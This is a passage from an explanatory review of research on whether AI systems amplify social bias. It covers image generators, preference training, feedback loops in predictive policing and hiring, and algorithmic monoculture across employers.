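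Automated exam marking suggests how the problem can arise with real people. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, studied models that score American pupils' answers to science questions. High-scoring answers by pupils still learning English made up less than 1% of the data, so mistakes on them added almost nothing to the total error that training minimises. A model can then come to treat the phrasing of fluent speakers as a sign of knowledge. The team applied the directional measure and split it into two kinds of error:

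amplification = (undeserved high scores for fluent speakers − undeserved high scores for learners) + (missed high scores for learners − missed high scores for fluent speakers)

Suppose that 20% of fluent speakers and 8% of learners deserve a high score. The model wrongly upgrades 3% of fluent speakers and 1% of learners, and wrongly downgrades 2% of fluent speakers and 4% of learners. It therefore gives high scores to 21% of fluent speakers and 5% of learners, which widens the gap from 12 points to 16. The formula gives the same four-point increase, half of which comes from wrongly downgrading learners more often than fluent speakers.

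### Image generators and their captions

An image generator can produce different images from the same prompt, so if a quarter of the engineers in its training data are women, it could draw a woman a quarter of the time. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) investigated why Stable Diffusion, a popular generator with public training data, seemed not to do this. They used four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]", for 62 occupations and generated 500 images for each combination. They compared the share of women in these images with the share in training images whose captions mentioned the occupation. For each occupation, they measured amplification as how much further the generated images were from a 50–50 split than the training images were.

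The first result was an average amplification of 12.57 percentage points, but captions and prompts are written differently. Nearly 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did, and people mention gender more often when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of captions for female mechanics contained a gender word, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A prompt that just says "mechanic" therefore resembles the captions without gender words, which mostly accompany pictures of men. Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers, but in only 10% of those whose captions did not mention gender, which matches the 10% of engineer images in which Stable Diffusion generated women.

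The team repeated the comparison with captions and prompts that were increasingly alike.

| Training captions and prompts compared | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

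On this evidence, about two-thirds of the apparent amplification came from the mismatch between captions and prompts. With the best-matched captions, the remaining amplification was statistically indistinguishable from zero for two of the prompts but not for the other two. This remainder may be underestimated, because the team selected similar captions with a language model whose own biases could have favoured stereotyped pictures. The last row is a lower bound, since most captions specify which gender to draw and people don't usually write prompts like that.

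A critic can fairly reply that someone who asks for an engineer still gets a man nine times out of ten. The study's findings are consistent with that imbalance but change the explanation for it, because the generator reproduced an association that was already in the relevant part of its data. Developers might reduce the problem by rewriting the training captions to resemble what users type.

*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) found that a generator's level of bias also depends on the settings used to make each picture. Generators of this type start from random noise and remove it in steps, and the user can choose the number of steps and how strongly the prompt steers the result. In one experiment, the team trained a model on faces where nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The same model produced pictures that were less skewed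 than the training data with weak steering and few steps, but more skewed with strong steering. The team's explanation for the increase is that strong steering pulls each picture towards the average for its category, and the average old person in that dataset is a man.

The team also asked Stable Diffusion for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women went from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. Image quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising, so users could get somewhat less skewed pictures by using fewer steps, without retraining the model. The team did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so this experiment shows that the number of steps affects the bias, but not whether the model amplified it.

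They raise a similar doubt about a well-known study by Federico Bianchi and others, which compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with real-world statistics. Such a comparison cannot show whether a model amplified the bias in its training data or just copied it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues nevertheless list the study among their evidence that models exaggerate their training data.

### Preference training

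The strongest recent support for the critics comes from a later stage of language model training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to give the kind of answers they want. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has it produce several answers to the same question and reinforces those that earn a higher reward than the others.

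In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training methods enlarge an imbalance of opinion in the training data. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, including 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans and others that divide people by education or religion. For each pair of groups, they built eleven training sets, in which the proportion of answers from the first group, p, rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters in five ways: with SFT alone, or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both in either order.

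Their agreement score is the number of a model's answers that match the first group's majority, divided by the number that match either group's. A model amplifies bias when this score is further from one half than p is, on the same side. If 70% of the training answers came from Democrats and the model sided with Democrats 85% of the time, the amplification would be 0.15.

All five training methods amplified the imbalance on questions covered in training. On other questions, the models' opinions shifted in the same direction but by less. Picking the likelier label does not explain this result, because the amplification remained when the team used the models' probabilities for every answer instead of only the top answer. The amplification almost vanished when the models reasoned before answering, although they still leaned towards whichever group had supplied more of the data.

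Amplification was weakest when GRPO came last. The team suggests that when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, the answers earn similar rewards and GRPO has little to learn from. The choice of method also affected whether developers could undo a preference. In a test with one model and the two political parties, a second round of SFT on roughly balanced data removed any initial leaning. DPO on balanced data left the leaning nearly unchanged, and for some strongly partisan models no mixture of data restored balance once the training included GRPO. Preferences also passed to smaller models trained on a biased model's answers, although that training data contained no explicit questions of opinion.

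These experiments had the right baseline because the team knew exactly what was in the training data. They are less informative about commercial products because the questions were multiple choice, each group's majority answer stood for the whole group, and real training data seldom consist of opposing survey answers in fixed proportions. The experiments also measured political leaning, which is different from a stereotype about who can be an engineer.

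*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that a preference label records which of two answers is better but not why, so training on these labels can also reinforce a bias that happens to accompany good answers, possibly including stereotypes. Many developers use the labels to build a reward model, which scores answers automatically. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models gave higher scores to text that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, and also to text that repeated stereotypes about gender and professions. These opposite tendencies can cancel out to an average bias close to zero, so anyone testing whether preference training amplifies stereotypes has to measure each kind separately. The paper also found that different tests of the same bias disagreed.

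### Larger datasets and toxic text

Critics also argue that when developers collect more text and images from the web, partly to improve their models, they collect more hateful content too. Abeba Birhane and colleagues tested this claim in *Into the LAION's Den* (2023) by comparing two public collections of captioned images, one with about 400 million pairs and the other with about two billion. They used software to detect hateful captions and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection. Filters based only on the images did not remove all of it.

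The claim could have failed, since the rate might have stayed the same or fallen. But two datasets are a small sample, and they may differ in more than size, for example in how their makers filtered them. The finding also doesn't show whether models amplify bias, because a model could reproduce hateful content more or less often than it occurs in the training data.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter language models on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, which made it easier to suppress by adjusting their internal activity during text generation. After this adjustment, models trained on some toxic text had a better balance of low toxicity and general ability than those trained only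 on clean text.

This is consistent with Birhane's count. It challenges the inference that a worse dataset leads to a worse product, and only for developers who carry out the later treatment. The model was also small by current standards, and a method that suppresses insults may not reduce a preference for male engineers.

### From the data to the finished model

Li's and Liu's experiments suggest that the effect of one stage of training depends on the stages around it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, write that the field lacks studies that "quantitatively connect" imbalances in data with biases in models across the whole training process. Each stage could amplify, preserve or dampen a bias. Synthetic text, which makes up a growing share of training data, could hide a bias or compound it.

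They illustrate the gap with the example of a developer who wants an image generator's pictures of each profession to include the same percentage of women as official statistics report. Using that percentage in the training data is not enough, and no existing training method reliably produces the desired result. Companies have tended to correct the output instead. When DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts.

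By contrast, developers can predict a language model's overall error fairly well from its size and computing budget before they train it. To predict bias in the same way, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on data that differ in one known proportion, save copies after each stage, and measure the same disparity each time. Liu and colleagues did much of this for the final stages. Outsiders cannot do this for most commercial models. According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, nearly all the research they review came from people outside the major AI companies, who had no access to the training data, and without those data nobody can calculate the baseline.

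## Do biased decisions feed back and grow?

A disparity can also grow after training through a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data or people that later decisions depend on. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, makes this critique in *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), writing that hiring tools trained on past data "create runaway feedback loops exacerbating existing societal biases". She says the same of police software, which sends officers to mainly Black neighbourhoods, where their arrests become new training data.

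For bias to feed back and grow, the system's decisions must affect what people record, and someone must retrain the system on those records. The disparity must also increase from one round to the next. Even with a feedback loop, the disparity may settle at some level or shrink.

### Two districts with equal crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses crime records to direct police patrols. It distinguishes incidents that residents report from those that officers discover on patrol. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sends officers.

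Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the records show 11 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. One patrol discovers one crime a day wherever it goes, and nobody else records any. If the patrol always goes to the district with more recorded crime, it goes to the first district every day. The count is 12 to 10 after one day and 376 to 10 after a year. The gap grows without limit, and the police never learn that the districts have the same amount of crime, because they never visit the second one.

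Ensign and colleagues analysed a gentler rule, in which the chance of patrolling a district equals its share of the records. The second district then starts with 10 chances in 21. This process is called a Pólya urn. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn with 11 red and 10 black balls, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls settles at a random value that follows a Beta(11, 10) distribution. This value averages 52% and lies between 42% and 63% about two times in three.

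Under this rule the first district ends up with more patrols in about 59% of cases, and the second in the other 41%. The gap in recorded incidents still grows without limit, but the first district's average share of patrols stays at its starting value. The loop therefore preserves the initial bias on average and adds a large random error, which the police cannot correct from their own records.

The result is worse when the districts differ. Say a patrol finds crime on 11% of its visits to one district and 10% of its visits to the other. Ensign and colleagues define a good allocation as one in which patrols match crime, so the first district should get 11/21, or 52%. But if it gets 52% of the visits and each visit is also more productive, it will supply 55% of the new records:

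(0.524 × 11) ÷ (0.524 × 11 + 0.476 × 10) = 0.55

Patrols then move towards 55%, which raises the share of new records to 57%, and so on. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run the first district gets every patrol. The proof depends only on how often officers find crime, so it would also apply if the districts had equal crime but officers searched people more readily in one of them. That case is closer to what the critics have in mind.

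### Correcting the records

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to throw away some of the discovered incidents. If police spend 90% of their days in one district, they should drop 90% of the incidents they discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in the other. With equal crime and one discovery a day, 100 days produce 90 records in the first district and 10 in the second. The police keep 9 from each. In general, if the first district gets a share x of the patrols and the crime rates are a and b, the records they keep are in proportion to

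x × a × (1 − x) and (1 − x) × b × x

The patrol shares cancel out, leaving the true ratio of crime, a to b. Police can do this without changing the software, since they only filter its input.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial program that assumes each crime temporarily raises the risk of more crimes nearby, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. They simulated a year of policing 300 times. With ordinary inputs, the predictions varied widely from run to run and did not converge on the true ratio. With filtered inputs, they fluctuated around it.

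Residents' reports also weaken the loop, because people call the police from districts that officers did not visit. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that the error does not disappear, but their formula suggests it can become small. If reported and discovered incidents count equally and both match true crime, the share of patrols x that goes to the district with more crime settles where

(h − l)x² + 2lx − h = 0

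Here h and l are the higher and lower crime rates. For rates of 11% and 10%, the formula gives 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%, whereas using only discovered incidents leads to 100%. For equal rates it gives 50%, so an initial lead of 11 to 10 eventually disappears. Whether a real system develops runaway feedback therefore depends heavily on which records its users feed into it.

Two assumptions limit these results. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, and if so, their correction may not work. The model also assumes that crime stays constant, although patrols may deter it and so leave less to record. Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) found that patrols sent by an algorithm reduced serious property crime in a large American jurisdiction. But a randomised evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana, by the RAND research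 institute found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*.

### Simulated patrols in Oakland

The best-known evidence about predictive policing is also a simulation. Kristian Lum of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) and William Isaac applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. Lum's summary, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (HRDAG, 2016), reports that the algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods. Estimates from public health surveys suggested that drug use was much more widespread. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that the software would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, despite similar drug use.

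That finding shows the algorithm reproducing a disparity in police records. To show that the disparity would also grow, Lum and Isaac assumed that police find additional crime wherever the software sends them. The algorithm then recommended the same places even more strongly.

Critics of the study objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the study used drug crime because health surveys provide an independent estimate of drug use, and that any reasonable model would have made similar predictions from the same data. This is a good defence of the general mechanism, but it is less persuasive for burglary, which victims usually report themselves. Lum answers that residents' reports may be biased too, but that bias need not grow with each patrol.

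### Los Angeles by coin toss

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a randomised trial of real patrols in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with twenty boxes, 500 feet on each side, to patrol when they had time. The algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a human crime analyst chose them on others, in random order, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

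Black and Latino people made up nearly the same share of those arrested on the analysts' days (86.2%) as on the software's days (86.6%). These figures count only Black, Latino and white people and adjust one division for its unequal number of days. A test across the three divisions found no significant difference (p = 0.70). By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with a share on the software's days from one percentage point lower to two points higher, so a large shift in the divisions as a whole is unlikely.

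The trial was much less informative about what happened inside the boxes. Police made about twice as many arrests in the software's boxes as in the analysts' (326 against 169), but this was still only 6% of all arrests on those days. In the Southwest division, the Black share of arrests inside the boxes was 70% under the analysts and 76% under the software. With so few arrests, the true difference could be anywhere from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 17. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to better predictions, since arrests per recorded crime were the same or lower. Critics could object that they distrust recorded crime as a measure, though patrols affect it less when victims file the reports.

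The trial could not have detected a runaway loop. The software's maps and the analysts' maps alternated within the same divisions, so an analyst could use on Tuesday whatever records the software's patrols had created on Monday. A bias that built up over months would have affected both kinds of day. The trial also compared the software with analysts who may have had the same bias. Arrests made up only 1.6% of the roughly 1.5 million contacts Los Angeles officers had with the public each year, and Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops and searches. They limit their conclusion to this type of software and write that "pessimism may be warranted" if police feed it data on arrests or discretionary crimes.

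The Markup (2021), a news organisation, notes that PredPol's founders carried out this research. They had an interest in the result, but their numbers fit what Ensign's model would predict for software that relies on residents' reports. The Markup's own investigation found that PredPol's predictions in use disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. That disparity could have come from the original records without any feedback loop.

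### People who learn a model's bias

A feedback loop can also run through people's judgement. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, with 1,401 participants across its experiments. In the main experiment, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified groups as more sad 65% of the time.

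Another 50 people then did the task with this network. They gave their own answer on each trial before seeing the network's, so they could not simply copy it. They had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network. This rose to an average of 56.3% with it, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology (d = 0.84, or 0.84 standard deviations), and to 61.4% in the last block of trials. When Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with human partners, people's answers did not change significantly.

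This is partly because the network was more biased than the human partners and partly because people trusted it more. When participants believed the network was another person, they still learned its bias, but less of it.

The network exaggerated bias because its training data were noisy. It reproduced a 3-point bias when trained on otherwise accurate labels, but when trained on random labels with the same bias, it output "more sad" every time, for much the same reason that a classifier overshoots on uninformative photographs of cooks. People's bias roughly doubled in one round, from 3.1 points in the first group to 6.3 in the last, because the network multiplied it by five and people then absorbed about two-fifths of the network's bias. If they absorbed the same fraction from a network trained on accurate labels, 3 points would shrink to just over 1, and the bias would fade over repeated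 rounds.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In one, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points shifted their estimates by about 2 points (d = 0.28), and an accurate algorithm made people more accurate. In another, 100 people chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. After they saw pictures from Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, they chose white men 38% of the time, up from 32%. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly. Glickman and Sharot replicated several of these results in their own follow-up experiments, but did not establish how long the effects last.

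### Recruiters and their recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied a decision with more obvious consequences, asking 528 Americans recruited online to screen job applicants for 16 occupations. Each scenario had two white candidates and two equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates, all men, plus one unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to choose three of the five. The team discarded trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, so in every remaining trial they had to favour one group.

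The team simulated the recommendations. In the moderate conditions, they set the bias to match how strongly three real language models preferred white candidates, or reversed the direction of that bias. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs across a range of recommendations.

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
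| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Always against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly, whichever direction the bias ran. Those who said the recommendations were poor were still influenced by them in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift choices by about 13% against the stereotype, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

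The experiment is strong evidence that human review may fail to remove a model's bias. It does not show that people enlarge the bias, since participants matched moderately biased recommendations and were less biased than severely biased ones. Wilson and colleagues note that results from earlier experiments differ on this point. The participants in this experiment made hypothetical choices and had nothing to lose from a bad hire, so professional recruiters with more time might resist more. The final analysis used 1,526 scenarios, after the team excluded several hundred because of an error in the recommendations.

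### From the user back to the model

Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite the hiring experiment by Wilson's team as evidence that "biases thus compound across generations" of models, but they give no source for the claim that biased choices feed back into training data. Wilson's team did not train a model on the participants' choices, and Glickman and Sharot did not retrain their network on the answers of the people it had influenced. Wilson's team is more careful in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, writing that such loops "can also exist" in policing, education and hiring.

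The complete feedback loop has been proved in the urn model and reproduced in simulations. Laboratory experiments have shown people taking on a model's bias and, in one case, bias passing from people to a model and then to other people. None of the field studies described here measures whether a disparity grew as a deployed system learned from its own decisions.

Police could test this by randomly assigning whole districts to use software trained on either ordinary or corrected records for a year or more. If the loop is important, patrols in the districts using ordinary records should match an independent measure of crime, such as a survey of victims, less closely after each round of retraining. In hiring, an employer could have recruiters judge a random sample of applications without the software's recommendations, then compare successive models trained on those decisions with models trained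 on assisted decisions. If the models trained on assisted decisions became no more biased than the others, that would count against the claim that bias compounds.

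## When many institutions use the same models, are the same people rejected?

Critics worry that when many institutions rely on the same system, someone it misjudges cannot simply try elsewhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who was turned down by one employer after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to mark him down for a mental health condition.

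This situation is called algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, where a disease that kills one plant can kill them all. Critics claim that it leads employers to hire worse people and, separately, that the same applicants are rejected everywhere.

### How a better algorithm can leave employers worse off

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan made the first claim precise in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, one after the other in random order. Each firm ranks candidates using either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The evaluators make independent mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

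A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one applicant is outstanding and the rest are useless. An evaluator has a 50% chance of ranking her first and the algorithm has a 70% chance. When either fails, she ends up at a random place in a long list, where nobody will find her. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
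|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| The algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, the chance that one of them hires the candidate is 70%, compared with 75% if both use evaluators. A second evaluator may correct the first one's mistake, but firms that use the same algorithm rely on the same ranking, so the second firm can't correct a mistake in it.

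*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on how much employers can lose in this way, for any number of firms and algorithms. When each firm follows its own interest, the people hired are worth at least half as much as under the best possible combination of methods. In the example, the best combination is one firm using each method, which gives an 85% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, so the firms lose less than a fifth.

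The proof starts from the people the firms would hire under the best combination of methods. If at least half of their value lies in people earlier firms have already hired, the firms together already have at least half of the best possible value. Otherwise, more than half lies in people who would still be available when a firm's turn came, and the firms could expect at least that much in total if each switched method on its own. Since no firm wants to switch, they must already be getting at least that much.

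This guarantee requires that the better of two candidates be at least as likely as the worse to rank higher, wherever the other candidates are placed. Biased rankings weaken it. If the right order of two candidates is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the best possible total can be up to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)² times the actual total. At δ = 0.2, the firms are guaranteed only 39% of the best possible total. With arbitrary rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

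Robert Kleinberg's team conclude that monoculture does not seem to gravely threaten overall welfare. A loss of half would still be serious, though that bound describes the worst case and does not estimate what real employers lose. "Welfare" here means the total value of the people hired, so the result does not measure how often the same applicants are rejected.

### Counting the people whom everyone rejects

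For that second claim, Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced a measure of outcome homogenisation, the excess of shared rejections over what the baseline predicts. It is a ratio:

outcome homogenisation = observed share rejected by everyone ÷ (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)

Here r₁ to rₖ are the rejection rates of the k decision-makers, and their product is the share of people all of them would reject if they decided independently. Suppose three banks refuse 40%, 50% and 60% of applicants. If they decided independently, all three would refuse the same 12% of applicants. If 30% are actually refused by all three, the ratio is 30/12, or 2.5.

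The ratio can mislead on its own. If ten banks each refuse half of their applicants and decide independently, about 0.1% of applicants will be refused by all ten. A ratio of 10 raises that share to about 1%, so about 99% still get at least one loan. It also matters whether researchers count all rejections or only mistaken ones, because identifying mistaken ones requires knowing who deserved the loan.

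*Picking on the Same Person* tested whether decision-makers that share components, such as training data, produce more homogeneous outcomes. On standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. How developers adapted the model made a significant difference, so the overlap in whom institutions reject can vary even when they start from the same model.

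*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains one way shared data can cause shared mistakes. If one person in a thousand is qualified in an unusual way, a random training set of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody like that, and every model trained on it may then reject such people. Training extra models on the same data would not help, but tripling the data would cut that chance to 5%. Other mistakes come from random choices during training, and developers can sometimes make these much less likely to be shared by training a separate model for each institution, even on the same data.

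### Different companies, same wrong answers

Employers who buy from different AI companies may still not avoid monoculture, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a second collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

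Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models built on the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the team controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

The team then simulated a job market with real résumés. Each firm picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Independent random choices would leave out 0.3%, and a single ranking shared by all the firms would leave out 75%. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but much less than 20 independent choices would have. But every firm was filling the same job, so they had good reason to agree about unsuitable applicants.

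### Four million job applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) were the first to track the decisions of one vendor's deployed hiring algorithms across many employers. The vendor, pymetrics, gave them records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

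Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants. The employer made the final decision, but a typical position attracted about 2,400 applications, and staff were unlikely to look at applicants the model had not recommended.

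Under American guidelines, a group faces adverse impact, a sign of possible discrimination, if its selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics passed this test. It recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The team also tested each position separately, because pooling positions can hide disparities. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates could still be equal.

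| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's members who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated groups equally | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants. The team expect they underestimated the problem, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race. The games contained no names or other overt signs of race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. These disparities are not evidence that monoculture makes discrimination worse. Testing that would require comparing these employers with similar ones that used a variety of vendors.

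The evidence on repeated rejection is closer to the critics' claim. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. For every number of applications, the share of people rejected for all of them was also significantly higher than the team's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate. Only 522 of the 3.4 million people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% figure represents about 21 people. The result for four applications is more reliable because 35,712 people applied to four.

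Some employers used identical models, but very few people applied to more than one of those employers. A more likely explanation for most of the pattern is that pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them, so one bad session could count against someone at several companies.

To find out whether applying more widely would help, the team had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. Since no one applies for 495 jobs, the team also limited each person to jobs connected, through shared applicants, to the ones they had actually applied for. With that limit, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

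### Why independence can be the wrong baseline

Assuming that rejections are statistically independent is a poor way to estimate what would happen without monoculture, because some applicants are better than others. Suppose half of the applicants are strong and half are weak. Employers share no software and judge everyone separately, and each rejects 20% of the strong applicants and 80% of the weak ones. Each employer then rejects 50% of applicants overall, so the formula predicts that 0.1% of people who apply to ten employers will be rejected by all of them. The actual share is 5.4%, nearly all of them weak applicants, so the ratio of actual to predicted is 55 even though the employers share no algorithm.

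That 5.4% is higher than the 4% in the pymetrics data, so real differences between applicants could explain some or all of the field study's result.

Bommasani's team tried to support their baseline with an earlier experiment by the economist Patrick Kline and others, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every employer ignored was close to what it would be if employers decided independently. But Kline's team had designed the applicants to be equally appealing, which left little for employers to agree about, even if they would agree about real people. The experiment therefore cannot show how often ordinary employers reject the same real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality, and that this affects their finding on repeated rejection but not the one on adverse impact.

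Tests of language models have the same problem, because some questions are harder than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim's team had used. They borrowed a formula from educational testing:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the total into a probability. Models count as independent if they agree no more often than these quantities predict. When Jo's team allowed questions to differ in difficulty, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. In hiring, the applicant's quality corresponds to the question's difficulty.

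This correction can also hide a real monoculture. Researchers have to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a question that all the models fail because of a shared weakness just looks hard. Jo's team saw no excess agreement when they analysed only OpenAI's models, but they did see it after adding models from other companies, some of which could answer questions that OpenAI's models failed.

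Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. A defender of the industry could therefore keep adding to the baseline and never have to admit that monoculture exists, while a critic who always assumes independence would find it almost everywhere. They advise researchers to choose baselines on theoretical grounds, include a diverse set of models, and report whether the result holds under every reasonable baseline. Following this advice, they concluded that the larger leaderboard does show some monoculture, since its models clustered by developer rather than by what they were good at. They could not tell whether the smaller leaderboard does.

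### Unequal exclusion

A good baseline is easier to find for differences between groups, because researchers can give the same qualifications to people of different ages, races and genders. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) did this with ten open language models from different companies. Each model received a vacancy and two synthetic career profiles and chose which applicant to interview. The researchers changed the name and graduation date on one profile to produce eight combinations of race, gender and age, and repeated each choice 20 times. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time.

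The researchers compared each model before and after post-training. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of this increase need not worry critics, because it came from the models getting better at matching qualifications to vacancies, which made them agree more often. If all ten models had agreed perfectly, about half of the applicants would have been excluded, because each comparison has a loser.

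The differences between groups are harder to defend. After post-training, exclusion ranged from 12.2% for the least affected group to 21.7% for the most affected, mainly because of age. Exclusion averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for equally qualified younger ones. Post-training made models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose an older applicant, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. Race and gender had no such consistent effect, and the models tended to prefer Black and female applicants.

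The age gap is good evidence that models from separate companies can acquire the same bias. It is weaker evidence about real hiring, because the profiles were short lists of traits rather than full résumés. The models had at most 35 billion parameters, and employers may use larger ones. A model might also have treated an early graduation date without extra work experience as a career gap.

### The case for monoculture

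Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture is as harmful as critics suppose, although Raghavan co-wrote the model that started the debate. They mainly argue that the number of jobs does not depend on who ranks the applicants. If 90 firms have one job each and 100 people apply, ten will be left without work whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A shared ranking also does not mean that an applicant rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them, since the first firm hires the top person and the next firm hires the runner-up.

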